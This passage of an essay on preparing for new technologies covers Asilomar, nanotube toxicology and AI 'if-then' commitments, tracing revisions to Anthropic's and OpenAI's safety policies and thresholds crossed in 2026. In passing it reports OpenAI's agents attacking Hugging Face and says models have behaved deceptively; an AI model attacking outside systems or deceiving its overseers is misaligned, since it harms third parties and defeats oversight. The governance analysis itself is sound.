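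The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 had much more control. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and in July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues had publicly asked laboratories to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed at Asilomar to let most work resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would not go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them considerably within three years, as no evidence of danger appeared.

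Recombinant DNA techniques already existed when scientists met at Asilomar, although the meeting is often cited as a success for early preparation. The participants knew which experiments worried them, and few laboratories could do those experiments. The participants also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Nobody can say how much harm the precautions prevented, since the experiments may have been safe anyway. The stronger argument for the precautions, which Collingridge would have made, is that they were easy to loosen.

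Nanotechnology's clearest safety problem came from materials that factories were already making. Toxicologists were testing tiny particles and fibres while some people worried about self-copying machines. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Researchers could suspect this without speculating about molecular factories, because they knew what asbestos does. Genus and Stirling attribute to Collingridge the related idea that people who lack knowledge of a new technology can often learn from decisions about similar ones. A 2004 report by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which included two pages on Drexler's machines, had recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.

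Studying present materials was clearly the better way to find this danger. It would not have helped Szilard in 1933, when there was no chain reaction to study and the only warning came from calculation. Preparation did the most good at Asilomar and in nanoparticle research, where people could name a specific mechanism of harm and the organisations that would have to act. Szilard could also name a mechanism, but he did not have the cooperation he needed.

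### Deciding now what to do later

People who disagree about when a technology will arrive can sometimes agree on what to do if it crosses a measured threshold. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explains how such a promise, which he calls an if-then commitment, could work. He helped develop the idea, and companies published the first policies of this kind in late 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

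Karnofsky's example is an AI model that could guide somebody without expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a threshold such as giving a malicious person with a college education, $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of success. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must ensure that determined users cannot get such help from it, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it. People who expect this ability next year can accept the commitment, as can those who never expect it, because it mainly requires testing until a model gets close.

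But testing is difficult because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting people try to build and release a weapon. Most testers give the model an easier test, such as biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing one proves little, so these tests become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when a model seems close to the threshold. He also acknowledges that tests may never rule out a dangerous ability, and that the approach suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

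He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought early commitments could include an escape clause to keep careful companies from falling behind. The clause would release a company from its commitments if a rival without similar rules was close to building a more capable model.

Anthropic's revised policy shows how much depends on such clauses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, relies instead on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and external reviews, and includes an appendix on how competitors affect its commitments. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that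 Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that it had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a company can make such decisions without having committed to them in advance.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, many readers overestimated how much protection the old policy offered. Early planning can create this kind of false confidence.

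Anthropic lists further versions, 3.1 to 3.3, between April and May. Version 3.3 changed one of the danger thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Collingridge would have approved of rules that people can correct, but a threshold hardly binds a company that can change it as it gets close. A compulsory delay before any weaker rule took effect would still allow corrections and would make the promise more binding.

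*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a different check, asking what people would have promised a few years ago. It suggests that in 2020 they might have agreed to pause if AI appeared to behave deceptively, as models since have. The exercise helps guard against moving the threshold each time a model reaches it. But it is easy to choose a threshold for 2020 after seeing which ones models have passed, and some rules written that early would have been bad.

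OpenAI also changed its rule before it had to apply it. The version Karnofsky quotes barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards, and allowed release only at "medium" or below. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the ban with a requirement for adequate safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

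The threshold therefore led OpenAI to pause work, tighten its controls and limit access, but it did not stop development for long. The older rule would have allowed the release only if safeguards had lowered the danger two levels, from "critical" to "medium". The newer rule required OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards were adequate, and the company had a strong commercial interest in finding that they were.

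In November 2026, Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company's policy requires extra measures if it either observes or anticipates such a doubling. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in documents for its stock-market listing that it might soon reach the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the version filed on 10 November, which says that Anthropic had reached it, judging by expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

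A commitment of this kind is supposed to replace arguments about forecasts with a measurement, but Anthropic relied on a forecast to decide that it had crossed the threshold. That was reasonable because the measurement was inconclusive. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration was just below the threshold of 2, and uncertain enough that the true figure could easily have been on either side. Waiting for a clear result might have meant acting well after the doubling.

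On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. If a company took 60 days to build each model and needed the previous model to start the next, a 14-day wait would cut its pace by about 19%, and a 60-day wait would cut it by half. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could continue the work with older models.

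Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. He said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This preparation has an immediate benefit, whatever the next model can do. Amodei said the delay was voluntary and that no incident had prompted it. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic was willing to slow down in late 2026 than that a commitment could make it slow down.
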